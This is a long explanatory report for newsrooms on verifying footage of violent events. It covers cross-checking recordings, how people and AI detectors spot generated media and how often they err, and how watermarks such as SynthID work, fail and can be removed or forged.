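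PolitiFact lists six news organisations whose analyses show Pretti with a phone in his right hand. Separate analyses are useful because one team can misread a blurry frame. But the teams worked largely from the same bystander videos, so their agreement adds little evidence that the videos are genuine. The AI-enhanced stills of the shooting that circulated online were not additional recordings either.

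The videos did not establish whether the agents who fired knew that a colleague had taken the gun, and they could not show Pretti's intentions. Scheffler, who leads the Times' visual investigations team, writes that the team often cannot determine why someone does something.

Federal authorities had body-camera footage from several agents but refused for months to give it to state investigators. Minnesota sued in March. In July the state received the footage, officers' statements and Good's car (Nesterak, 2026, *Feds turn over evidence in killings of Renee Good, Alex Pretti*). Prosecutors were then still deciding whether to charge anyone over the two deaths. On 1 October the investigations were "far from over" (Blume, 2026, *Minneapolis ICE shootings*).

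### When the recordings are not independent

The simplest form of false corroboration is one clip posted by many accounts. Cropping or mirroring can disguise the copies, but synchronising them shows that they are the same recording, because two people can't hold their phones in exactly the same place and shake them in exactly the same way.

Coordinated accounts are harder to detect when each posts something different. The network that spread the Evin clip also included accounts that claimed to have heard the explosions. An editor who treated each account as a separate witness would have counted the same operators repeatedly. Even honest sources are often not fully independent, since they may work for the same agency or have watched each other's footage before giving an interview.

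Video models add a third way to fake independent recordings. SynCamMaster, which researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and several universities presented in late 2024, generates several synchronised views of one invented scene. ReCamMaster, from 2025, takes an existing video and renders it again as if the camera had moved along a different path. With a tool like that, a forger could use one bystander's clip to make a second that appears to come from another witness.

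The count of 15 pairs for six clips measures the difficulty only for a forger who makes each clip separately. If all the views come from one underlying scene, most details will match automatically. Computer games have always produced their views like this. Anyone could have recorded the Arma 2 strike that people passed off as real in 2020 from three sides, although all three recordings would have looked like a game. A forger can now take the geometry from a simple 3D model and use a video model to make the surfaces look realistic.

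It is unclear whether a set of generated clips would hold up under frame-by-frame analysis like that done in Minneapolis. An investigator comparing two clips can measure small inconsistencies that nobody notices in one. Generating a new view from somebody else's clip also means inventing whatever the original camera couldn't see, such as the far side of a car, and a genuine recording from that side would expose the invention.

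The best protection against forged footage is a recording that the forger doesn't control. On a busy street in Minneapolis, any stranger with a phone out could have recorded something that contradicted a forgery. On an empty road at night, three consistent views from three new accounts should make a newsroom more suspicious, because it is odd that so many people were there to film.

### One camera, or many that miss the answer

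Aronson and colleagues point out that many events are filmed by only one witness, which leaves nothing to synchronise. But a lone recording can be strong evidence if its origin is clear. On 14 January, between the killings of Good and Pretti, an ICE agent in Minneapolis shot and wounded Julio Sosa-Celis, a Venezuelan immigrant. Federal officials claimed that he and his roommate had assaulted an agent with a snow shovel. AP reports that a city-owned security camera recorded part of the incident, and the video contradicts the officials' claim, according to Axios' *New video contradicts ICE's original story about North Minneapolis shooting* (2026).

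The city owned the camera and released the video itself, so there was no anonymous uploader to trace. Other evidence also supported the video. Federal authorities had already dropped the charges against both men and opened an investigation into whether two officers had lied under oath. County prosecutors later charged an agent with assault and with falsely reporting a crime.

Having many recordings of an event doesn't guarantee that investigators can establish what happened. In 2020 someone shot and killed a Black teenager in a Jeep at a protest encampment in Seattle, where surveillance cameras, livestreamers and citizen journalists were all recording. For years the accepted account was that the people in the Jeep had attacked the protesters. OPB's *New video evidence upends the unsolved killing of a Black teen* (2026) describes an 18-month investigation that reviewed more than a dozen videos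 and challenged that account. Six years after the killing, police had not named a suspect.

### Evidence that isn't video

If nobody else filmed an event, other traces of it may still exist. Satellites that measure infrared light can detect fires, and Human Rights Watch used such data to work out when the strikes on Evin happened. But the sharpest sensor behind NASA's public fire maps has pixels 375 metres wide, passes overhead only a few times a day and can't detect fires through thick cloud. It can pick up a burning fuel depot but will miss a gunshot and usually a brief explosion. Even a good match is mostly evidence that the event happened, not that the footage is authentic, since a forger can look up the same public data.

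Medical evidence can help check what a clip shows. A doctor at the scene of Pretti's shooting swore that Pretti had at least three gunshot wounds in his back, according to ABC's timeline as retold in Que Onda Magazine's *Minute-by-Minute Timeline of the Fatal Shooting of Alex Pretti*. That fits the Times' reading of the video, in which an agent aims at Pretti's back and appears to fire at close range. The doctor didn't need the video to count wounds, so the two pieces of evidence are largely independent. But the forensic audio analysis that ABC cites, which found ten shots in under five seconds, used the videos' soundtracks, so it is a better measurement of the same recordings and not independent evidence.

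Messages and emergency calls can help establish when an event happened. The Star Tribune found a protesters' message, stamped 9:37 a.m., reporting that someone had shot an observer, so the shots at Good were fired no later than that. The Wall Street Journal's team searched police-scanner audio for when medics received the call about Pretti. Hospital admission records could also help, although a hospital under government control may not release them.

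Witnesses can describe what happened outside the frame. In its investigation of the Mariupol theatre, Amnesty combined witnesses' locations and their accounts of the damage with photos, videos and a mathematical model of the blast wave in a 3D model. The blast calculations allowed Amnesty to check the testimony without relying on anyone's memory. A journalist with only a phone can do a simpler version by asking a witness what was behind the person filming, preferably before the witness has seen the clip.

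## Looking for flaws in the image, by eye and by software

If a clip has no second recording and no witness, journalists can still check the picture itself for mistakes that a camera wouldn't make, or run the file through a detector. Both methods can expose a fake, but neither is much good at showing that a clip is genuine.

### The cues, and what became of them

GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* lists the mistakes journalists learned to look for in early AI images, such as fused fingers, misaligned ears, painted-on teeth and protest signs that read "STTPO THE MADNESSS". Mangled hands helped expose fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest in 2023. By 2025 the leading image models drew hands correctly, and some also spelled words correctly. The guide describes an experienced fact-checker who declared a generated picture authentic because a hand in it had five fingers. A sixth finger is still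 good evidence of a fake, but having five doesn't show that a picture is real, because most fakes now get this right.

The last column below is a rough judgement for late 2026.

| What to look at | Typical mistake | How useful it still is |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, ears, teeth | Extra fingers, asymmetrical eyes, uniform teeth | Rarely, with leading models |
| Lettering | Jumbled signs and number plates | Less and less |
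| Grooming | A disaster victim with perfect hair and skin | Weak, since a forger can ask for dirt |
| Perspective | Parallel edges that don't meet at one point | Useful if the scene has straight lines |
| Shadows and reflections | Positions that don't fit one light source or mirror | Useful, but slow to check |
| Cause and effect | Someone crosses soft sand and leaves no footprints | Useful in clips with visible contact or liquids |
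| Continuity | A door or a damaged wall changes shape between frames | Useful, especially when the camera moves |

Anyone can test perspective with a ruler tool. Edges that are parallel in reality, such as the rows of windows along one wall, should converge on a single vanishing point when extended. Any building photographed from a corner has two vanishing points, one for each visible wall, so the GIJN guide is wrong to treat a second one as a sign of AI. Perspective can also make the shadows in a real photo fan out, so the guide's advice to check that all shadows point the same way can mislead. The sounder test is to draw lines from several points on objects through the matching points on their shadows. With one light source, the lines should all meet at one point, often outside the frame.

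BBC Verify used several of these cues in November 2025 on a video with a million views on TikTok that supposedly showed a victim of Sudan's civil war. In the video, a woman holding a baby runs from a car on a dirt road. Her right hand looks deformed, the number plate has jumbled symbols, and she leaves no footprints in the sand. The video was 12 seconds long, and most commercial generators at the time made clips of 10 to 15 seconds. BBC Verify accepted that any one of these details might not be enough, but concluded from all of them together that AI had generated the video.

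The conclusion is almost certainly right, but the method is less reliable now because newer models usually get hands and lettering right, and some can make much longer clips. The missing footprints are a better clue, provided the ground was soft. The best evidence came from outside the picture: two apparently coordinated accounts had posted 120 videos in ten days, almost all about 12 seconds long and nearly all with the same background music. Someone collecting footage from dozens of witnesses' phones, as people sometimes do, wouldn't end up with clips of such uniform length. TikTok banned both accounts after the BBC asked about them.

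### How well people do

People who know they are looking for fakes do somewhat better than chance with video. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, half of them real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On average, they predicted their own scores well but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to other people. Those who were too sure of their individual judgements tended to call clips real and were more willing to share them.

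Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar overall figure, 60%, with 87 viewers and 36 clips. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips made by image-to-video, the technique probably used for the Evin clip, but only 43% of the clips generated from text. The difference may lie in the generators and not in the technique, because the text-to-video clips came from Veo 3 and the image-to-video clips from another model, LTX Video. There were also only six clips of each kind.

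For *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), Shi, Jiang and colleagues gave Veo 3.1 the first frame of a real video and a description of the scene. In the laboratory, 40 people watched each five-second clip twice and judged 78.4% correctly. In one generated clip, juice pours from a dispenser but the level of the liquid never changes. Viewers mostly followed the stream the first time and looked more at the level the second time. The clips came from a collection built to show physical events, so their mistakes were probably easier to spot than mistakes in smoke over a rooftop. The experiment doesn't show how much the second viewing helped, because nobody answered after the first, but watching a clip twice takes a newsroom very little time.

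Results for still pictures vary widely. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people judged 85.2% of portraits correctly. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were right 54% of the time in a test that used Midjourney images selected for difficulty.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) helps explain the spread. In the study, 136 lay people saw the kind of photos that turn up in consumer disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, along with imitations from six generators. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but participants caught 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An average over several generators mostly reflects which ones the researchers picked, while a forger will pick the most convincing one.

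Participants also rejected 35.8% of the real photos, including about half of the real receipts. Slower answers were less accurate, presumably because the harder pictures took longer. The fastest fifth of answers, with a median of 12 seconds, were 72% correct, and the slowest fifth, at about two minutes, were 61% correct.

None of these experiments used breaking-news footage, and several of the generators already have successors. The participants also knew that some of the pictures would be fake, while an editor scrolling through a feed may not be thinking about that possibility.

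### How a detector learns

Developers train a detector on two sets of pictures, one real and one generated. According to *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Montreal AI research institute Mila, researchers took 3 million real images from a public collection for the OpenFake dataset and turned their captions into prompts to generate 1 million synthetic counterparts. The subjects need to match because a detector trained on real streets and generated cats would learn to recognise cats instead of generated images.

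In a typical set-up, a neural network gives each picture a score *p* between 0 and 1, where 1 means fake. The training software then computes a penalty:

penalty = −ln *p* if the picture is fake, −ln(1 − *p*) if it is real

The penalty for scoring a fake at 0.9 is 0.11, while the penalty for scoring it at 0.1 is 2.3. The software adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this millions of times. The network comes to rely on whatever separates the fake images from the real ones, often regularities in the fine detail that are too faint for people to see.

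The score therefore shows how closely a picture resembles the fakes in the training data compared with the real pictures. The network still produces a score, often an extreme one, for a picture unlike either set. *Reliable Deepfake Detection* (Balodhi, Bayliss et al., 2025) reports this problem in the BBC's in-house detector, which was about as accurate as commercial ones but often overconfident on ambiguous or unfamiliar pictures. Part of the paper's remedy is to score the same picture several times while randomly switching off parts of the network. If the scores vary a lot, journalists know not to rely on any of them.

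### Why detectors fail on news footage

Each generator leaves slightly different traces, so a detector can miss images from a generator it wasn't trained on. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tried three free classifiers on ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars, and all three missed every image.

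Compression removes even the traces left by familiar generators. Social media platforms shrink and recompress what people upload, and fine detail is lost first. Wojciak and anlen describe one such case from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, the WITNESS group that examined the Evin clip. The group received a suspected AI video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine, but the resolution was too low for the group's detection models to give a conclusive result.

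Filming a screen causes a subtler problem, because the new file is a real camera recording with real sensor noise, even if the video on the screen was generated. A newsroom also can't treat re-recording as suspicious in itself. On the same day as its Sudan analysis, BBC Verify authenticated security-camera footage of a deadly car explosion in Delhi, which someone had apparently filmed off a monitor with a phone, like the Borhan Street clip.

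Like that clip, much war footage also shows explosions rather than the faces that many detectors are built to analyse.

A detector that gives one score for the whole frame can miss a small inpainted region when the rest of the image is genuine. The Rapid Response Force had two such cases in 2025, a picture of Nigerian officials at the Tokyo International Conference on African Development and one of Ukrainian children holding signs related to Azov, a Ukrainian military unit that critics accuse of far-right sympathies. Wojciak and anlen call changes like these exceptionally difficult to detect.

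Detectors also react to harmless editing. In Georgia, detection software flagged a video used as evidence against protesters as AI. Somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area, which the group's experts recognised as ordinary editing. A journalist who saw only the score could easily have reported that the prosecution had used a deepfake.

### Error rates in recent tests

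The most relevant test for newsrooms is small. Three employees of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, took 15 real images of the war in Iran from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth, and used AI to make two edited versions of each (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). The light edits improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edits changed the meaning, for example by making a missile hit a ship. The table shows how many of the 15 images in each group the detectors flagged as AI-generated.

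| Detector | Real | Light edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(For Hive's heavy edits, the published count and percentage disagree.)

ScamAI advertises 95.3% accuracy but wrongly flagged 40% of the real pictures. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause false alarms, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. The two detectors with no false alarms missed more heavy edits than the others did. Their lack of false alarms is also limited evidence of reliability, because a tool that wrongly flags 18% of real pictures would have about a one in 20 chance of making no errors on 15 of them.

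The column for light edits is hard to score. A flag is correct in the sense that AI altered those pictures, but the ship and the smoke in them are still real. These tools don't assess whether a picture misrepresents an event, which is what a newsroom wants to know.

Rettinger and colleagues compared the three free classifiers with three forensic tools, including the InVID-WeVerify plug-in that journalists also use to extract video frames. Forensic tools produce maps for a person to interpret. One common method, error level analysis, resaves a picture at a known compression level and shows where the pixels change most, which can reveal a pasted region with a different compression history. The classifiers identified 92% or 93% of real images as real but caught only 48% to 70% of the fakes. Investigators using the forensic tools caught more fakes, but high-contrast colours and repetitive architecture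 caused false alarms. With InVID-WeVerify, they identified only 38% of the real images as real.

General-purpose chatbots err on the side of calling a picture real. Tan and colleagues gave their photos to four, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The four never called a real photo fake in 800 judgements, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They were therefore only about 1.06 times as likely to call a real photo real as they were one of these fakes (100% against 94.1%), which makes an answer of "real" practically worthless as evidence against such fakes. An answer of "fake" is much stronger evidence. On portraits, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports better results for newer models, though their confidence was still a poor guide to whether they were right.

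Good test material for detectors is hard to maintain. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by WITNESS, Microsoft and Northwestern University. It has samples from 43 image generators and 13 video generators, plus real cases from the Rapid Response Force, some of which the experts couldn't resolve. It was released without scores for any detector. Roca and colleagues say they can't stop vendors from training on the benchmark, so they advise organisations not to use it to choose which detector to buy. Microsoft lists the latest update as spring 2026, before the current video models came out.

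The BBC's tests in early 2024 also found no detector that worked well on every type of fake (Gorriz-Blanch, Bayliss and colleagues, *An evaluation of generated/manipulated image detection*, 2024). The BBC has since built its own detector, using more than a million partly manipulated images, and some BBC Verify journalists have been testing the prototype. Bayliss, the BBC's senior data scientist, writes in *Deepfake detection for journalism* (2025) that those journalists urgently wanted a tool for video, which was still in development. His team was collecting videos for a private test set because companies had already trained on many of the public ones. He gives no error rates for the detector.

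### One day's intake

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips in a day and 20 of them are generated. Its detector flags 80% of generated clips and, with a false alarm rate of 5%, one in 20 genuine ones. (All of these figures are made up, though 5% would be a respectable rate on the evidence above.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 980 genuine clips | 49 | 931 |
| 20 generated clips | 16 | 4 |

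Three out of four flags are false alarms, even though the detector is working properly. There are so many genuine clips that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber all the fakes.

Now suppose that after a big attack half of the 1,000 clips are generated. The same detector flags 400 fakes and 25 genuine clips, so 94% of its flags are right. On both days a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 16 (80 ÷ 5), but those odds started at 1 to 49 on the first day and even on the second. The detector doesn't measure how common fakes are that day, so a displayed result of "94% likely AI" can't be taken as the chance that this particular clip is fake. An unflagged clip isn't safe either, since 100 of the 575 unflagged clips on the second day are generated.

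### What a score can add to a decision

On the quieter day, a newsroom could sensibly use the flags to decide which clips to examine first, since checking 65 clips is much less work than checking 1,000. If it automatically rejected the flagged clips, it would lose 49 genuine ones. Dark, blurred and heavily compressed footage sets off more false alarms, so most of the lost clips would probably come from people filming in war zones with cheap phones and bad connections.

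A high score can also justify holding a clip back while a journalist asks the source for the original file. It is most useful when the file is a good copy and the scene has no overlays or filters. A high score is a poor basis for reporting that a clip is fake without other evidence, such as the source photo of the Evin gate. A low score should barely change anyone's mind, because so many fakes score low.

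Running more detectors helps less than might be expected. The five detectors in NewsGuard's test disagreed on 35 of the 45 pictures, and even when detectors agree, they may be wrong, because tools trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. The four chatbots in Tan and colleagues' test tended to fail on the same pictures, but people mostly failed on different ones, so it is better to combine a tool with a human check than to use two tools.

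Rettinger and colleagues have some evidence for this. A professional investigator who looked at the pictures before running the classifiers was right 94% of the time. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time, and when they disagreed, the investigator was usually right. But this was one person, looking mainly at faces and at images from older generators such as Midjourney 6, so a newsroom shouldn't expect the same accuracy from its own staff on footage of an airstrike.

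A human rights group once sent the Rapid Response Force footage so graphic that some of the experts chose not to watch it and relied on the tools alone. Luckily, several tools gave consistent results, but with fewer experts watching the footage, they were less likely to catch an error the tools shared.

A newsroom can measure a detector's false alarm rate on its own material instead of relying on the vendor's figure. The test requires genuine clips of the kind the newsroom usually receives, compressed by the same platforms, which most newsrooms already have in their archives. If the detector flags none of 60 such clips, the true rate is probably below 5%. To measure how many fakes the detector misses, staff would have to generate some with current models, pass them through the same platforms, and repeat the test whenever a major new model comes out.

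## Watermarks in generated media

A watermark is a signal that a generating tool adds on purpose, unlike the accidental traces that detectors look for. Software built to read the signal can test for it directly, and a match is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence, since many tools add none or add one that the newsroom's software can't read.

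### Labels, metadata and invisible marks

The simplest mark is a visible label, such as the video model's name in the corner of a clip. Viewers can read it without software, but anyone can crop it out, as with the fake satellite images from Google Earth. OpenAI lets users ask for a visible label on an image, but few forgers will ask for one.

Metadata can hold much more than a watermark, including which tool made the file and when. A cryptographic signature also shows whether somebody has tampered with the record. But metadata sits beside the picture in the file and is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it.

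An invisible watermark is a slight change to the pixels or the sound, too small for people to notice. Because it is part of the picture, a screenshot usually copies it too. It holds less information than metadata, so OpenAI now puts both into its images. (Some systems also use the watermark to look up a signed record that a file has lost.)

### How SynthID marks a picture

The most widely documented invisible watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical paper, describes two neural networks. The encoder adds the mark to a finished picture, leaving it nearly identical. The decoder scores how strongly any picture seems to carry the mark.

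The developers train both networks to work together:

1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. The training software alters the picture as people do online, for example by cropping, compressing, rotating or filtering it.
3. The decoder receives altered pictures with and without the mark and has to tell them apart.
4. The software adjusts the networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, but keeps the difference between the original and the marked picture below a fixed limit.

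The limit in the last step keeps the mark invisible. A stronger mark would survive more damage, but people would start to see it. To check whether the mark was visible, team members looked at original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted to be right only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

The encoder works on the finished picture, so Google can use it with any image generator, including other companies'. The mark can also carry a short message. In the version Google offers to partners, the message is 136 bits long, enough to record which company or model made the picture.

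SynthID embeds a video's watermark in its pixels. The decoder can locate the segments that carry the mark, which could help a journalist find a few generated seconds in otherwise genuine footage. The published tests cover only still images, though, and video compression may damage the mark differently.

### From a score to a verdict

The decoder's score becomes a verdict only when somebody chooses a threshold. Gowal and colleagues describe a way of doing this with a set of pictures known to be unmarked. For each new picture, the software computes

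*p* = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

Suppose there are 9,999 unmarked pictures and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then *p* is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. A rule that reports a mark whenever *p* is at most 0.001 would count this picture as marked. The rule wrongly flags no more than about one unmarked picture in 1,000, provided that uploaded pictures resemble the 9,999.

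A stricter rule would cause fewer false alarms but miss more of the watermarks that compression or editing has weakened. The numbers below are invented, and the second column covers only badly damaged pictures.

| Rule | Damaged marks found | False alarms | Weight of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 6,000 |
| Middle | 75% | 0.1% | 750 |
| Loose | 90% | 5% | 18 |

The loose rule finds 50% more watermarks than the strict one, but a match is then only about as strong evidence as a flag from an ordinary detector. Watermark developers therefore usually choose a very low false alarm rate and accept that some watermarks will be missed.

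The software can also compare the score with those of pictures known to be marked, and abstain if the two comparisons don't clearly favour one answer. Google's public checking site gives only two results, "detected" and "not detected" (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). According to the site's help text, "not detected" means there was no confident signal, so that result presumably covers doubtful files as well as unmarked ones.

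In its own test of the partner version, Google marked 10,000 photos and applied 30 kinds of everyday alteration. With the false alarm rate set at 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks. When each alteration was at its most severe, it found 99.72%, compared with 83.37% for the best rival system. Detection was lowest, at 98.06%, when several severe alterations were combined.

These results are very good, but they come from the developer, and nobody in this test tried to remove the mark. Google's documents for the public site give no error rates.

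### Who adds marks, and who can check them

At first, Google gave few outsiders access to the decoder. In May 2025 it announced a checking site for invited testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. That November it let anyone check images in the Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*), and in December it added video. On 7 October 2026 it opened the checking site to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*).

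The site reads marks from four companies. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, so a journalist who asks it about a ChatGPT image may be correctly told "no" and wrongly conclude that the image is not AI-generated. Meta and ByteDance have their own watermarks and checking sites, which the EBU, the alliance of public broadcasters, surveyed for newsrooms (EBU, 2026).

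| Company | Mark | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in images, video and audio | Gemini or the SynthID site |
| OpenAI | SynthID in images since May 2026 and audio since July 2026 | OpenAI's checker or the SynthID site |
| Nvidia | SynthID, at first in video from a hosted preview of its Cosmos model | SynthID site |
| Kakao, a South Korean internet company | SynthID | SynthID site |
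| ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices | SynthID in audio since June 2026 | Not on the SynthID site's October list |
| Meta | Its own Content Seal | Meta's checker |
| ByteDance | Its own invisible marks, in media from TikTok, CapCut and other apps | TikTok's preview site |

Apple said in September 2026 that it would add SynthID to most edited images in a software update later that year, depending on the edit (MacRumors, *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*). When the checking site opened in October, support for Apple's marks was still "coming soon" (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

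ElevenLabs adopted the SynthID watermark in June (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*), but Rijo doesn't list it among the companies whose marks the site could read in October. A cloned voice could therefore carry a SynthID mark that a journalist using the site can't find.

A newsroom with a clip of unknown origin may have to check it for watermarks on three or four sites. OpenAI's site doesn't accept video, so journalists have been uploading screenshots instead, according to the EBU. Checking hundreds of clips is even harder because Google's terms bar automated checks on its site and limit daily uploads. OpenAI offers automated checks, but only for its own watermarks.

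### What a hit and a miss are worth

Suppose that 40% of the fakes a newsroom receives carry a mark it can read, and that 0.1% of genuine clips set off a false alarm. (Both numbers are invented, although the second matches the setting in Google's test.)

- A hit is 400 times as likely from a fake as from a genuine clip (40 ÷ 0.1), so it multiplies the odds of a fake by 400.
- A miss is only about 1.7 times as likely from a genuine clip as from a fake (99.9 ÷ 60).

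On the quiet day in the detector example, when 20 of the 1,000 clips were generated, the watermark check would find eight of them and raise about one false alarm. The detector found 16 but also flagged 49 genuine clips. A journalist could act on the watermark hits almost immediately, but 12 fakes would still be among the clips the check didn't flag.

A fake may have no readable mark for several reasons. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the marking step. Many companies use no watermark, or one that Google's site can't read. The file may predate the watermark, as with ChatGPT images from before May 2026, or compression and editing may have damaged the signal. Google also warned that some AI edits in its photo app could be too small to mark, such as a change to the colour of a background flower (*We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor*, 2025).

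Watermarking more files doesn't solve this problem. Journalists need to know what share of deceptive clips carry a mark, and they can't work that out from a count of marked files. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reports such a count, but nearly all of those files were presumably never meant to deceive a newsroom. The EBU notes that labelling rules in the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. These rules may push more companies to add marks, but they will have little effect on a propagandist with an open model.

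The 40% is also an average over careless and careful makers of fakes. Someone who makes a fake storm for fun probably uses whichever app is on their phone. A professional team, like the one that spread the Evin clip, can choose a tool that leaves no readable mark. If only 1% of such a team's clips carried one, a miss would have a weight of about 1.01, so the newsroom would learn almost nothing from it about the fakes that matter most.

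### Marks in fact-checks

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, supporters of Iran circulated generated videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv. Some still carried visible labels from Google's Veo, so viewers could identify them as generated without any software. Alimardani and Gregory think the uploaders had probably forgotten about the labels.

Invisible watermarks have helped identify AI-generated media that had no visible label. In January 2026, a circulating picture appeared to show federal agents with Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after his arrest. A SynthID check identified it as AI-generated, according to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026). The fake video of damage to the Kerch bridge also had a SynthID watermark. This was better evidence that the video was AI-generated than the detector's score of 99.8%, because the watermark linked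 it to a particular company's tools.

The Intercept had a bad experience using Gemini to check a photo for SynthID, Google's watermark. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted an altered photo in which activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appears to cry during her arrest. Reporters uploaded it to Gemini, along with a cropped copy and an unaltered version that Kristi Noem had posted less than an hour earlier. According to Gemini's response, SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the altered photo and the cropped copy, and The Intercept published that finding.

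Google then told the reporters it couldn't reproduce the result. When they tried again, Gemini called the White House image an authentic photograph, described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic and didn't mention SynthID. In a third attempt, it said a SynthID check had found that Google's AI had not made the image. Google never explained the discrepancy, and The Intercept couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third was a miss.

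At least the second answer looks like a failure of the chatbot and not the watermark, since Gemini described the wrong version of the photo. The three answers didn't cast doubt on the alteration itself, because Noem's version showed Levy Armstrong composed in the same scene, and her lawyer, who was there, said she had not been crying. But the reporters lost their evidence that Google's tools had made the change.

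Lead Stories found a more systematic fault that summer. Its staff opened four chats in Gemini and gave each one a real and a generated file, in different orders (Schenk, 2026, *Warning*). In every chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when they asked about the second. A real video could therefore get a false "yes" if someone had checked a generated one earlier in the same chat. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and Lead Stories no longer found it in its tests.

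That fault probably doesn't explain The Intercept's results, because Gemini gave different answers about the three files in the first test. But both cases are reasons to prefer the separate checking site, which gives journalists the decoder's result without a chatbot relaying it. They also mean that a false alarm rate measured on the decoder alone understated the rate for journalists who used it through Gemini.

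Watermark checks have also missed generated images. The EBU saw SynthID fail on a photo of a screen showing a Google-generated image. Fake security camera footage filmed off a monitor could escape detection in the same way. The EBU also cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis that found Meta's checker failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the checker was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

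### Removing and forging marks

Watermarks can be attacked deliberately as well as damaged by everyday use. An attacker can remove a mark to pass off generated media as genuine, or forge one to make genuine footage look generated. Forgery could be very useful to a government that wants to discredit a video of its soldiers.

In 2023, computer scientists at the University of Maryland reported that they could break all the watermarking methods then available (University of Maryland, *Watermarks Aren't the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*). Newer systems are tougher, and a 2026 Ars Technica article is titled *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break*. But the EBU notes that tools claiming to remove SynthID marks are already online. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and that they tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

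They train the decoder on damaged pictures and on some deliberate attacks to defend against removal. To defend against forgery, they make each mark depend on the content of its picture, so that copying the mark onto another picture is less likely to work. They also suggest comparing a marked picture with a stored record of what the company's tools have generated. A picture with a forged mark would have no matching record, but keeping these records is expensive and may be practical only for a limited time.

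Google can update the decoder whenever it learns of a new attack, but it can't update the marks already in billions of pictures. Those pictures keep any weakness of the encoder that marked them.

A further risk of opening the decoder to the public is that attackers can use it to check whether their attacks have worked. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies add safeguards first, such as several watermarks or separate keys. Google requires people to sign in to its site and keeps a digital fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. Together with the upload limits, these measures slow repeated testing, though they also inconvenience honest fact-checkers.

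Young and colleagues also warn about "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. None of the fact-checks described here involved a forged mark, but if forgery became common, the weight of a hit would fall quickly. In the example above, if hostile users put marks on 1% of the genuine clips a newsroom receives, the share of genuine clips that produce a hit would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the weight of a hit would drop from 400 to about 36.

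### A mark identifies a tool

According to Google's help page, a SynthID hit means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. A real photo that somebody has merely sharpened can therefore carry the same mark as a wholly invented explosion. For still images, the checking site reports only whether there is a mark, so a journalist can't use it to find the altered region. Noem's version of the Levy Armstrong arrest photo showed exactly what had changed, whereas even a reliable SynthID result would have shown only that Google's AI was involved.

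A watermark also contains no information about the event. OpenAI publishes a sample result from its automated checker in which the signed metadata names the issuer, the model and the time of generation. That metadata is fuller than a watermark, but it has no field for what happened at the scene either. Ukrainian drones did attack the Kerch bridge on the day the fake video appeared, and a newsroom that treated the watermark as evidence against the attack would have got the story wrong.

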